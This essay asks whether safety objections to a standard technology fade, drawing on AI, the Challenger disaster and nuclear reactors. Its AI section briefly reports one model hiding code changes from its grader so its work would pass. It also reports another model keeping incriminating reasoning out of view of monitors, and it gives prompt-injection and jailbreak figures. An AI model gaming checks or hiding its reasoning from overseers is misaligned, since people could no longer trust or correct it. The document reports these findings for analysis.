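# Do safety objections to the dominant AI design fade once it becomes standard?

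## What it means for a safety objection to fade

A safety objection is a stated reason to think that a technical design will cause serious harm because of how it works. The claim that a car's brakes will fail is a safety objection, while complaints about the price of cars, the jobs they eliminate or their use by criminals are not. Critics often raise safety objections early, while several versions of a technology still compete. Then one version wins, makers copy it, engineers train on it and regulators write rules that assume it. The early objections may stop around then, and the reason is not obvious. The critics may have been wrong, the makers may have fixed the fault, or everyone may have got used to it.

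The same question arises for artificial intelligence, where leading developers now build their systems in much the same way and critics have raised safety objections to that design. Answering it requires distinguishing between whether people still use a design, whether they still object to it, and whether the objection was right. Makers can keep using a design for decades despite a correct objection, or drop one that was perfectly safe.

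### Dominant designs

A dominant design is the version of a technology that most makers adopt and that tools, training and rules are designed around. William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea in the 1970s from a study of the car industry. Ford's Model T is an example. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* recounts that Ford developed and sold five different engines between 1905 and 1909, with two to six cylinders, each a test of a new concept. Ford used that experience to develop the Model T, which came out in 1909. Within 15 years it was making 2 million engines of that one design a year, and it had improved the car only in increments.

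Once a firm has built its plant around one product, Utterback explains, even a minor change may force changes elsewhere in the process. Managers then discourage ideas that threaten the stability of the process and reward ideas that extend the life of the existing product. A safety objection that asks a firm to abandon its design is plainly an idea of the threatening kind, whether or not it is true. (Economists speak of lock-in where switching to another design costs more than any single adopter gains, even if the other design is better.)

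Scholars disagree about when a design counts as dominant. Murmann and Frenken (2006), in *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, reviewed the empirical studies and found several tests in use. Abernathy required almost complete diffusion through the industry. Anderson and Tushman required more than half of new sales for at least four years, and thought a dominant design could be recognised only in retrospect. The date also depends on whether one means a broad type of design or a specific version of it. Abernathy dated the victory of the internal combustion engine over steam and electricity to 1902, but that of the V-8 engine to the 1930s. Anyone who claims that objections faded after a design became standard therefore has to give a date, which will depend on the definition they use.

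### The standard AI design

The standard AI design is a large neural network that developers train on very large data sets, adjust with feedback and reinforcement learning, and increasingly run as an agent that uses tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build such a system in stages.

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Developers don't write rules for it to follow. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most leading models use a type of network called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the most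 important parts of the input, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

Pre-training yields a model with broad knowledge. Developers then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences or on whether the answer is verifiably correct, which suits mathematics and programming. Finally, developers turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and letting it pursue a goal over many steps.

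Rival companies work at a similar scale. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and more than 1 billion images, the highest bracket on the form for each. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the same two brackets, and lists among the text the preference data that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning.

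It is hard to tell whether all this passes Anderson and Tushman's test, because none of these sources gives sales by type of network. Public machine-learning leaderboards suggest that it does. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) found that transformers already led them in most language tasks, in speech recognition and on the largest image-classification benchmark. The paper also describes two waves of convergence. Neural networks pushed other methods to the edge of the field around 2015, and transformers later displaced other neural networks. Agents spread later still. An objection to neural networks as such has therefore had about a decade to fade, while an objection to agents has had very little time.

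### The main objections to it

Four safety objections to this design recur.

- Nobody can read its learned workings, because whatever the network has learned sits in its weights as a vast set of numbers.
- Developers train it on a stand-in for what they want, such as a rater's approval or a passed test, so it can learn to earn the reward without doing the job.
- Outsiders can manipulate it through its inputs, by rewording a forbidden request or by hiding instructions in an e-mail or web page that it reads.
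- Developers run it as an agent, so it may do damage before a person can step in.

There is evidence for several safety objections to the dominant AI design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood", that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and that the autonomy of agents makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) records that during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work so that the work would pass.

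The objection about inputs counts as a safety objection because the weakness is in the design. The model receives its user's instructions and a stranger's e-mail as the same kind of input, and has to learn which to follow. The objection is still close to a complaint about misuse, since it involves an attacker.

### Three measures of fading

A safety objection can fade in three ways: people voice it less often, fewer informed people believe it, or it has less effect on rules or designs. Any of these can happen without the others. Researchers measure the first by counting publications and testimony, the second by running surveys, and the third by reading laws, standards and engineering drawings.

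Engineers may believe an objection but keep quiet about it because their employer sells the design. A rule may keep an objection in force after people have stopped voicing it. Few people campaign for fire exits, for example, because building codes already require them. Conversely, critics may repeat an objection for years without any maker or legislator acting on it. If the people who doubted a design leave the field when it becomes standard, a survey of those who remain will show less concern than before, even though nobody has changed their mind.

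At the end of 2026, safety objections to the standard AI design were having a growing effect on rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. They also report that the White House's SI (for "Super Intelligence") Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The bills are only proposals, and requiring evaluations can make the rules much stricter without changing the design.

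Concern has increased at least once. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models behave in ways it did not intend from "very low" to "low", after incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. This is one developer's judgement of its own products, but it counts against the idea that familiarity with a design only calms the people who work on it.

Objections to the same design can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted hidden instructions significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra was less likely to put incriminating information there. The release therefore weakened the objection that inputs can manipulate the model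 and strengthened the objection that its workings are unreadable. A single index of "concern about AI" would have averaged the two and might have shown no change.

### Four outcomes

An objection is *answered* when people stop raising it because evidence refuted it or a change to the design removed its cause. For example, drivers of early cars started the engine with a hand crank, which could kick back and break an arm. The electric starter replaced the crank and so removed the danger.

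An *absorbed* objection stops being a reason to reject the design and becomes a research or engineering task within it. One current example is hidden instructions, which engineers call prompt injection. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark built by outside testers, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The figure was still 24.4% when Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen. Developers also stack several safeguards so that the failure of one matters less, a strategy that the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls "defence-in-depth". All of these efforts keep the existing design. Whether an absorbed objection is eventually answered depends on how the work turns out, which nobody can tell from the fact that it has begun.

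An objection is *dormant* if people have stopped raising it even though neither evidence nor a redesign has answered it. For example, tenants who once worried about the brake on an old lift may stop mentioning it after ten years without an incident, even though no one has inspected the brake.

A *persistent* objection is one that informed critics still press after the design has become standard. The complaint that nobody can read a neural network's learned workings is persistent for now, since a large international panel of experts still lists it among the difficulties of managing AI risk. It also partly fits the category of absorbed objections, because many researchers now work on the problem. An objection counts as persistent if informed people still treat the problem as a reason to hold back or reject the design, rather than only as something to fix.

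For the same reason, counting how often papers mention an objection is a misleading way to judge whether it has faded. Once the objection becomes an engineering task, papers about it may multiply even though hardly anyone still argues against the design. A researcher has to read each paper to see whether its author opposes the design or wants a problem in it fixed.

### Why silence settles so little

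Answered and dormant objections look the same from outside, because in both cases people have stopped talking. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds between two explanations, makes the difficulty exact:

P(answered | silence) / P(dormant | silence) = [P(silence | answered) / P(silence | dormant)] × [P(answered) / P(dormant)]

By definition, critics fall silent both when an objection is answered and when it goes dormant, so both probabilities inside the first bracket on the right equal 1, and the bracket drops out. The silence rules out persistence but doesn't change the relative odds of an answer and dormancy. Someone who thought an answer was twice as likely as dormancy should still think so after learning that the critics have gone quiet. Sociologists of technology use the word "closure" for the end of a dispute by any means, whether or not anyone was proved right.

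Fishman and Hancox-Li warned in 2022 that if the whole field settles on one kind of model, researchers may become tied to a path they would not choose again, and the workings of models may become more opaque. If a search some years from now found no one repeating this warning, the search would not show why. Researchers might have shown that other methods are still easy to switch to and that the common model has become easier to inspect, or a new generation might have learned only that model and never thought to raise the concern.

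Timing can help show whether an objection was answered. An objection that stops soon after a published test or a redesign was probably answered, while one that fades slowly as the product spreads, without any such event, probably was not. It is even better to check whether the design still has the feature people objected to. Cars no longer have the crank, for example, but the tenants' lift still has its old brake.

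### What would count as evidence

The strong form of the claim is that objections fade *because* a design becomes standard. If so, people should voice and believe an objection less after the design is widely adopted, even if nobody has tested the objection or fixed the fault. The decline should also be steeper for the winning design than for a losing design with the same fault. Evidence against the claim would be informed critics objecting at the same rate as before, concern rising as incidents accumulate, or objections nearly always stopping only after a test or a fix. In that last case, objections would still fade, but for good reasons.

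An accident caused by a fault people had stopped mentioning is strong evidence of dormancy in that case, but weak evidence of how common dormancy is. Investigators who look back from a disaster can usually find someone who warned of it, while hardly anybody writes the history of a warning that no disaster followed. To estimate how common dormancy is, researchers need sets of warnings chosen without regard to whether a disaster followed.

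Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Theories of how technical disputes end describe ways objections can fade, but not how often each occurs. Detailed histories of nuclear reactors, leaded petrol, genetic engineering and software establish the order of events, which helps distinguish objections that were answered from those that lapsed without an answer. Studies that count many warnings come closest to measuring how often objections fade. Surveys and experiments reveal what people believe but do not publish. The written record of AI research shows which objections to neural networks and language models researchers dropped, and what they were doing about them at the time. Tests of deployed AI systems, and the conduct of the companies that run them, can show whether a fault remains after people stop arguing about it.

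## Theories of why disputes over a design end

Economists have mostly tried to explain why people keep using a design, and sociologists why they stop arguing about it.

### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns to adoption if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, and small inducements to change sides would then probably fail. Machines can follow the same pattern, either because makers improve a technology as they gain experience with it or because users benefit from having what others have. For example, the overview *Path Dependence* points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge when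 more of its connecting railways use it.

Arthur's model has two designs, A and B, and two types of adopter. Type R prefers A and type S prefers B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, with each type equally likely, and each picks whichever design is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose that R values A at 10 and B at 8, that S values them the other way round, and that each earlier adoption of a design adds 0.5 to its value for everyone. If d is A's lead, meaning the number of people who have adopted A minus the number who have adopted B, then A's advantage over B is:

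- for R: (10 − 8) + 0.5d = 2 + 0.5d
- for S: (8 − 10) + 0.5d = −2 + 0.5d

In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, S switches to A once A's lead exceeds the gap between S's values for B and A divided by the bonus per adoption, which here is 2 / 0.5 = 4. At a lead of exactly 4, S has no preference. Once A leads by more than 4, everyone who arrives afterwards picks A, and the same happens for B if it gets more than 4 ahead. Since leads are whole numbers, the contest is over when either design gets 5 ahead. From a level start, that takes 25 adoptions on average, and each design wins half the time.

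A safety objection can have a large effect during those first adoptions. Suppose critics of A persuade enough people to cut type R from 50% to 40% of new arrivals. The standard formula for a random walk between two barriers then gives A a chance of winning of 1 / (1 + 1.5⁵), or about 12%. If the critics persuade the same number of people after A is five ahead, nothing changes, because both types already choose A.

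| A's lead | A's advantage for R | A's advantage for S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 40 | 22 | 18 |

Suppose a regulator accepts the objection and puts a safety penalty on A, such as a tax or the cost of extra equipment. At a lead of 20, the penalty must exceed 8 to win back S and 12 to win back R. A penalty of 5, which would have been decisive at the start, now changes nobody's choice. At a lead of 40, the penalty must exceed 18 to have any effect. The objection may still be as true and as well supported as it was at the start. Arthur warns that policy is on a "razor-edge", since small subsidies for the excluded technology do nothing and large ones drive out the dominant technology.

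The model leaves out much that matters for safety. It assumes that adopters know exactly what each design is worth to them and consider only their own payoff. If a design mainly endangers other people, such as those who live near a factory, the danger doesn't affect the adopter's choice until a law or a lawsuit makes the adopter pay for it. But the bonus from adoption may include improvements in safety. Arthur notes that experience with a technology leads to more reliable versions of it, so widespread use can sometimes answer an objection. Lock-in may also not occur if the benefits of further adoption run out, and both designs can then share the market.

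*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter to explain why an early lead can last. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys on his typewriter to stop the metal typebars from jamming, which led to the QWERTY layout. Other inventors soon built typewriters that avoided the problem, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. The industry nonetheless settled on QWERTY in the 1890s, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing. By then people had learned to touch-type on it. Employers wanted machines that matched the available typists, new typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had, and nobody wanted to pay for retraining. Makers could change their keyboards for less than it would cost to retrain typists.

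Economists still argue over whether QWERTY is worse than its rivals. David argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that a market's dependence on its own history is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Lock-in is therefore not evidence for or against the objections of the winning design's critics.

These models explain which design people use, not what they believe about it. Half of the people who adopt A after lock-in are type S. They would still choose B if both designs were equally common, and they can keep saying so. *Sprayed to Death* (Cowan and Gunby, 1996) applied the theory to farming, where chemical pest control remained the dominant method despite many claims that it was inferior. An objection can therefore persist after lock-in, although critics will find it much harder to get anyone to act on it.

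### Why an unused design can't prove itself

In Arthur's model, adopters know what both designs are worth. In practice they often have to use a design to find out, which gives the one already in use a further advantage. The economist Robin Cowan analysed this problem as a "multi-armed bandit", which *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) describes as a slot machine whose arms pay out with different probabilities. A gambler wants to win as much as possible over time but can learn about an arm only by playing it. The study applied the idea of lock-in to light-water reactors, which had a head start because the US Navy had adopted them for submarines.

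Suppose design A has a long record and works 60% of the time. Design B is new, and experts think it equally likely that B works 80% or 30% of the time, which averages 55%. A buyer who cares only about the next purchase will choose A. Every later buyer will do the same, because buying A yields no information about B. The estimate for B therefore stays at 55%, even if the true figure is 80%.

A patient government could pay for some trials of B, but this might not be enough. Even if B is the better design, its first trial has a one in five chance of failing. After one failure, the probability that B is the good version drops from 50% to about 22%, and its expected success rate drops from 55% to about 41%. The government might reasonably stop there and never discover its mistake. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, found that central control can increase the expected value of the whole process,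 but that one technology will still come to dominate, and it may not be the best one.

Once a design becomes standard, its defenders can cite thousands of hours of operation, while critics who argue that a rival would be safer have only calculations and perhaps a prototype. If serious accidents are rare, a few trials of the rival won't do much to settle whether it is safer. The critics may give up because the standard design's success keeps them from gathering the evidence people ask for.

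### Momentum and the dilemma of control

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, thought economists' accounts left out the people and organisations that grow up around a technology. He developed the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article about the German chemical industry. Engineers there had learned to make ammonia by reacting hydrogen with nitrogen at very high pressure. They had the skills, laboratories and equipment for high-pressure chemistry, so they looked for other ways to use them, first making methanol and then synthetic petrol. By the early 1930s their employer, IG Farben, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it was eager for government support, which it got from the Nazi regime in 1933.

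According to Hughes, society can shape a technology fairly freely while it is young. As it matures, it acquires specialised workers, university teachers, suppliers, investors and regulators, who all have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Objections then have less effect, even if just as many people object. The theory also predicts that objections will often be absorbed, because the many engineers committed to a design will tend to treat any fault in it as a problem to solve.

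Bijker and Law (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, reject the idea that technologies have an "inherent momentum" and argue that somebody must always be pushing them. Their disagreement with Hughes is smaller than it looks, because he also traced momentum to people and institutions. The criticism is still useful, because anyone who attributes a design's survival to momentum should be able to identify who would lose by changing it and what they did to prevent that.

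In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem for regulators that is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, too many people depend on the technology for it to be changed easily. The dilemma implies that as experience with a design grows, a correct objection should gain support but become less likely to change the design.

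An article in the UCLA Law Review, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts that this tension is real but argues that the record of the past forty years refutes its strongest form. Regulators have done well against dangers that work in familiar ways, even if the technology is new. For example, chemists already know what the exhaust gases from a new engine do. Regulators did make car makers clean up their cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. They have also coped with some complex systems, such as civil aviation, where a small number of competent organisations can build in several layers of protection and learn from minor failures. The article finds control harder where the causes of harm are new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and hard to define.

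The article also describes a related argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely catch, and political pressure favours optimistic estimates. This uncertainty is enough to allow overfishing, even if no one refutes the pessimists, provided that the people who benefit from the catch have more influence than those who would suffer from the fishery's collapse.

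### Closure and the cost of dissent

Sociologists have paid more attention to how the argument stops. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) proposed studying technology the way sociologists had begun to study scientific controversies. They argued that different social groups see different problems in the same machine. Many young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and took some daring to ride, while women and older men had reason to regard it as dangerous. In Pinch and Bijker's account, designers keep producing variations until no relevant group still sees a serious problem. The dispute has then reached closure, and people begin to take the design for granted.

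Closure can happen because the problem has gone. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, recounts Pinch and Bijker's view that low wheels and air tyres solved the safety problem that women and elderly men had found in high-wheeled bicycles. That objection was answered by the definition used here. But Pinch and Bijker were interested in two other ways of reaching closure, neither of which requires anyone to fix the fault. *The Social Construction of Technology* defines them clearly:

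- In rhetorical closure, someone declares that no problem remains, and the relevant groups accept it. An advertisement that calls a bicycle almost perfectly safe may end the argument whether or not the bicycle is safe.
- In closure by redefinition, people attach the design to another problem, so that the old complaint no longer matters to them.

The air tyre is an example of redefinition. According to *The Social Construction*, John Dunlop thought of it as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it at first because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists didn't care about vibration. They changed their minds when it turned out to be faster, though nobody had shown that it was less ugly or easier to make. In the same way, people could come to value a design for its speed or convenience and stop asking whether it is dangerous.

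In this theory, whether a dispute has ended depends on which groups count as relevant. If the people exposed to a danger have no say in the design, the dispute may end without them. The philosopher Langdon Winner criticised the approach in 1993 for this reason, and for paying little attention to what happened to people after a design became standard. The idea of closure is also hard to test, because a researcher who counts only those who took part in the dispute as relevant will find that it ended when those people stopped arguing.

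Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, argued in *Science in Action* (1987) that a dispute ends when continuing it takes more resources than critics have. Supporters of a claim connect it to instruments, earlier findings, funders, companies and laws. A critic who wants to reopen the question has to challenge all of these, which may mean building a rival laboratory. Most critics can't do this, so they turn to something else.

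In Latour's theory, people can fall silent without changing their minds. The theory predicts that critics who don't need the field's money or approval will hold out longest. An accident should bring others back, since it gives them public attention and free access to evidence that would otherwise have been expensive to gather. The theory can't distinguish an answered objection from a dormant one, because Latour deliberately refused to treat good experimental results and a hostile employer as different kinds of obstacle to dissent.

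### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people kept seeing evidence of a fault but came to regard it as acceptable. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, the second as a backup to the first.

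Engineers objected to this joint before the shuttle first flew. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly under load, although its designers had expected it to close more tightly. Over the next two years, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center called the design unacceptable in memos. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, replied that the seals would still work, and NASA kept the joint.

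On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres. The design had assumed that gas would never reach the rings. Thiokol then cut deeper notches in other rings, tested them under pressure and found that they still sealed, so engineers concluded there was a safety margin. When more damage appeared in 1984, they compared it with these test results and the damage they had already accepted, and recommended that flights continue.

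In January 1985 a shuttle took off after unusually cold weather. Its booster joints were at about 12°C, and gas blew past the primary rings in two of them. On a flight that April, gas burned through a primary ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, and damaged the backup. NASA managers formally barred further launches until the problem was resolved, then waived that constraint for each flight that followed. That July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill people.

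The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than the weather for the January 1985 launch. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as they had been in January 1985. NASA managers objected that the link with cold was unproven, because gas had also leaked past a ring on one of the warmer flights. Thiokol's managers then discussed it among themselves and withdrew the recommendation.

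The flight record contained better evidence than anyone presented that night. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. The O-rings in the joints between booster segments were damaged on all four flights with joints at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from the same data. But people on the call had compared the flights with damage only with one another. They left out the 16 flights without damage, which provided nearly all of the evidence that warm joints were safer.

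Diane Vaughan went through NASA's records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had generally followed the rules. Many people had concluded that managers knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Each time the shuttle's O-rings were damaged, engineers reported and analysed the damage and found a reason to consider it an acceptable risk, and managers approved their finding. That finding became the standard for judging the next case. No single step was very large, but after several years they were accepting damage that the original design did not allow. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and the phrase has since spread to medicine, aviation and discussions of AI agents.

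The theory predicts that an objection will weaken as a flawed system survives. Survival is some evidence of safety, but often much less than it seems. A rocket with a 1 in 25 chance of being destroyed on each flight would still have a 38% chance of surviving 24 flights. The theory also requires repeated warning signs that end harmlessly, so it explains little about faults that produce no visible symptoms before a disaster.

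The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain what she should have explained by power. In his view, managers who had a launch to make overruled the engineers, who had not come to share a mistaken view of the risk. The events of the evening before the launch support him, as does Boisjoly's warning six months earlier. Vaughan could reply that engineers at Thiokol had themselves recommended flying after earlier damage, so by 1986 they were arguing against a standard they had helped to create. Both may be right about different years. Normalisation describes the official decisions between 1981 and 1984 well, but it describes poorly what the most worried engineers believed in 1985.

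A further difficulty is that Vaughan started from a disaster. Engineers on any complex machine find parts that behave differently from the design, investigate and carry on, usually without harm. If nothing goes wrong, people call this learning from experience. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank, suggests that Challenger was not a freak event, though both accidents happened in the same organisation.

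### The certainty trough

How much people trust a design may depend on how close they are to the work of making it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who interviewed designers of nuclear missile guidance systems, developed this idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy were fairly uncertain about them, because they knew how many assumptions the figures rested on. People who were committed to the missile programme but relied on others' figures were the most confident. People outside the programme, such as supporters of bombers, were the most doubtful. Plotted against distance from the work, uncertainty is high at both ends and dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

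American missiles illustrate why the makers had doubts. Test flights went from California to a target in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, which nobody had tried. An engineer who had worked on the guidance system could not read an accuracy figure without thinking about the untested route, though a general in a briefing could.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found a similar difference at NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He collected these opinions after the accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. Bijker and Law describe a case where the worry certainly came before the failure. Engineers knew that the pillars of a raised highway in Oakland, California, lacked spiral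 reinforcement and feared it might collapse in an earthquake, but there was no money to strengthen it. Drivers hardly noticed the highway until an earthquake brought it down in October 1989.

If MacKenzie is right, the share of people worried about a design can fall just because more people use it. Suppose half of its 100 makers and half of its 100 outside critics are worried, but only 10% of its 100 users. Overall, 37% of these people are worried. If the number of users grows to 10,000, with 10% still worried, and nobody changes their mind, the overall figure falls to 11%. A survey that combined the groups would seem to show the objection fading.

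MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on interviews, and it doesn't hold everywhere. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen studied climate modellers and reported in 2005 that some were too attached to their own models to judge them well, and that scientists who worked with observations were sometimes better critics. The makers of a design have more reasons to doubt it because they know it so well, but their pride and careers also depend on it.

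### Where the theories conflict

Several of these theories can be true at once, because they concern different things. Engineers might be locked into a design, afraid to criticise it and privately worried about it. But some observations would favour one theory over another.

Vaughan's and Collingridge's theories differ most clearly on near misses. If a series of failures causes no serious harm, Vaughan's theory predicts that people will become less concerned, whereas Collingridge expected experience to make the danger clearer. A study of near misses would have to record how people interpreted each one at the time, because after a disaster people may remember having been worried even if they were not.

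The theories also differ about the makers' own opinions. Normalisation implies that the people who handle the warning signs will gradually worry less, while the certainty trough implies that they will remain more doubtful than the users. To decide between the two, researchers would need to question the same makers repeatedly as their design spread, including those who had left.

Comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously would also help to tell these explanations apart. On Latour's account, critics stay quiet because they would lose too much by speaking, so their objections should reappear in a confidential survey or after they change jobs. If the dispute ended because people now see the problem differently, or because they have come to regard the fault as normal, anonymity should make little difference.

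Finally, researchers could look at what happens when switching designs becomes cheap, such as when a new tool converts old equipment or a government pays for the change. If lock-in ended the dispute, people who always preferred the rival design will move to it. If closure ended it, most people will keep their current design because they no longer think anything is wrong with it.

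## Light-water reactors, a case in detail

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which became standard in the United States in the 1960s and in most other countries later. Critics feared that waste heat from these plants would harm rivers and lakes, and that a reactor might melt if it lost its cooling water. The dispute over waste heat ended within a few years, mainly because utilities changed the plants. The dispute over core cooling became serious only after utilities had ordered dozens of reactors, and it outlasted the agency that tried to settle it.

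### How light water became standard

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which give off heat and more neutrons. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant to carry the heat away. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. "Light" distinguishes it from heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Engineers can combine fuels, moderators and coolants in many other ways. According to Cowan, about 100 reactor types seemed not obviously impractical in 1955, and engineers were still seriously considering about 12 in 1958.

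Early cost estimates gave little reason to prefer light water. Cowan cites a 1954 survey that estimated the cost of electricity at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour for a boiling-water reactor, one kind of light-water reactor, and 0.65 cents for a fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs. The most expensive design, which used a graphite moderator and liquid sodium coolant, was estimated at 1.03 cents, and the survey's author warned that even this gap might be within the margin of error.

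The US Navy, by contrast, wanted a reactor that would fit in a submarine and run reliably. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran its programme, preferred the pressurised-water reactor, the other main kind of light-water reactor. The submarine *Seawolf* had a sodium-cooled reactor, but John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that it was less reliable. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Rickover's team also adapted its work on an aircraft-carrier reactor to develop the first large civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had wanted to do more research first.

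General Electric and Westinghouse, both of which had worked on Navy reactors, then competed for civilian customers. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars this way, but they persuaded utilities to buy reactors.

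| Year | Nuclear units ordered in the US | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Nearly all of these were light-water reactors, and most were far larger than any in service. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926. European countries then adopted the design, and even France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water in 1969.

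### Whether the rivals were safer

Cowan compared light water with its two closest rivals, gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors. Much of the safety comparison depends on what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. In a light-water reactor the chain reaction stops, because the water was also the moderator, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. The core is compact, so it heats up quickly. A gas-graphite reactor contains a large mass of graphite that heats up slowly, and its coolant can't boil away because it is already a gas. In Canadian-type heavy-water reactors, the fuel sits in tubes that run through a tank of cooler heavy water, which can absorb some of the heat.

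This gives both rivals an advantage, but only in one kind of accident. Hot graphite can burn, as it did in 1957 at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for weapons. Canadian heavy-water reactors tend to gain power when their coolant boils, so they depend on shutting down quickly. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had the same tendency in a much more dangerous form. (It used graphite as its moderator and ordinary water as its coolant, so it was neither a light-water reactor nor a gas-cooled one.)

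Cowan cautioned that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defined the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived, and nobody can observe that for a design that lost. The operating figures are also ambiguous. Light-water reactors were less reliable than heavy-water reactors up to 1987, but the gap narrows when countries are compared rather than individual reactors, because Belgium and Sweden ran theirs extremely well. The case can therefore show what happened to objections to a standard design, but not whether the world chose the wrong reactor.

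### The waste-heat dispute

Steam power stations have to cool their steam after it passes through the turbines. In the 1960s they often used water from a river or lake and returned it 10 to 20°F (about 6 to 11°C) warmer. Nuclear stations needed about 50% more water than coal or oil stations of the same capacity, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account of the reactor disputes that largely takes the critics' side. The warm water could harm fish and encourage aquatic plants that made the water smell and taste bad. The objection to warm water was about safety only in a broad sense, since it concerned wildlife more than people, but critics raised it against the same stations and the same regulator as the objection about core cooling.

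Utilities could solve the problem with cooling towers or ponds, but they resisted at first because these were expensive and reduced the electricity a plant could sell. The AEC refused to require them, arguing that the law allowed it to regulate only radiation, and federal courts agreed. It also opposed bills to extend its powers unless they imposed the same conditions on coal and oil plants. In January 1969 *Sports Illustrated* accused the AEC of protecting power companies' investments rather than fish. Walker and Wellock consider the article distorted but say it added to a growing view of nuclear power as part of the pollution problem.

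They give two reasons why the dispute died out. Congress gave the AEC authority over waste heat in legislation that also covered most coal and oil plants, so nuclear plants would not be at a disadvantage. More importantly, utilities found that lawsuits, delays and public hostility cost them more than cooling towers. By 1971, most nuclear plants under construction or planned on inland waterways included cooling equipment.

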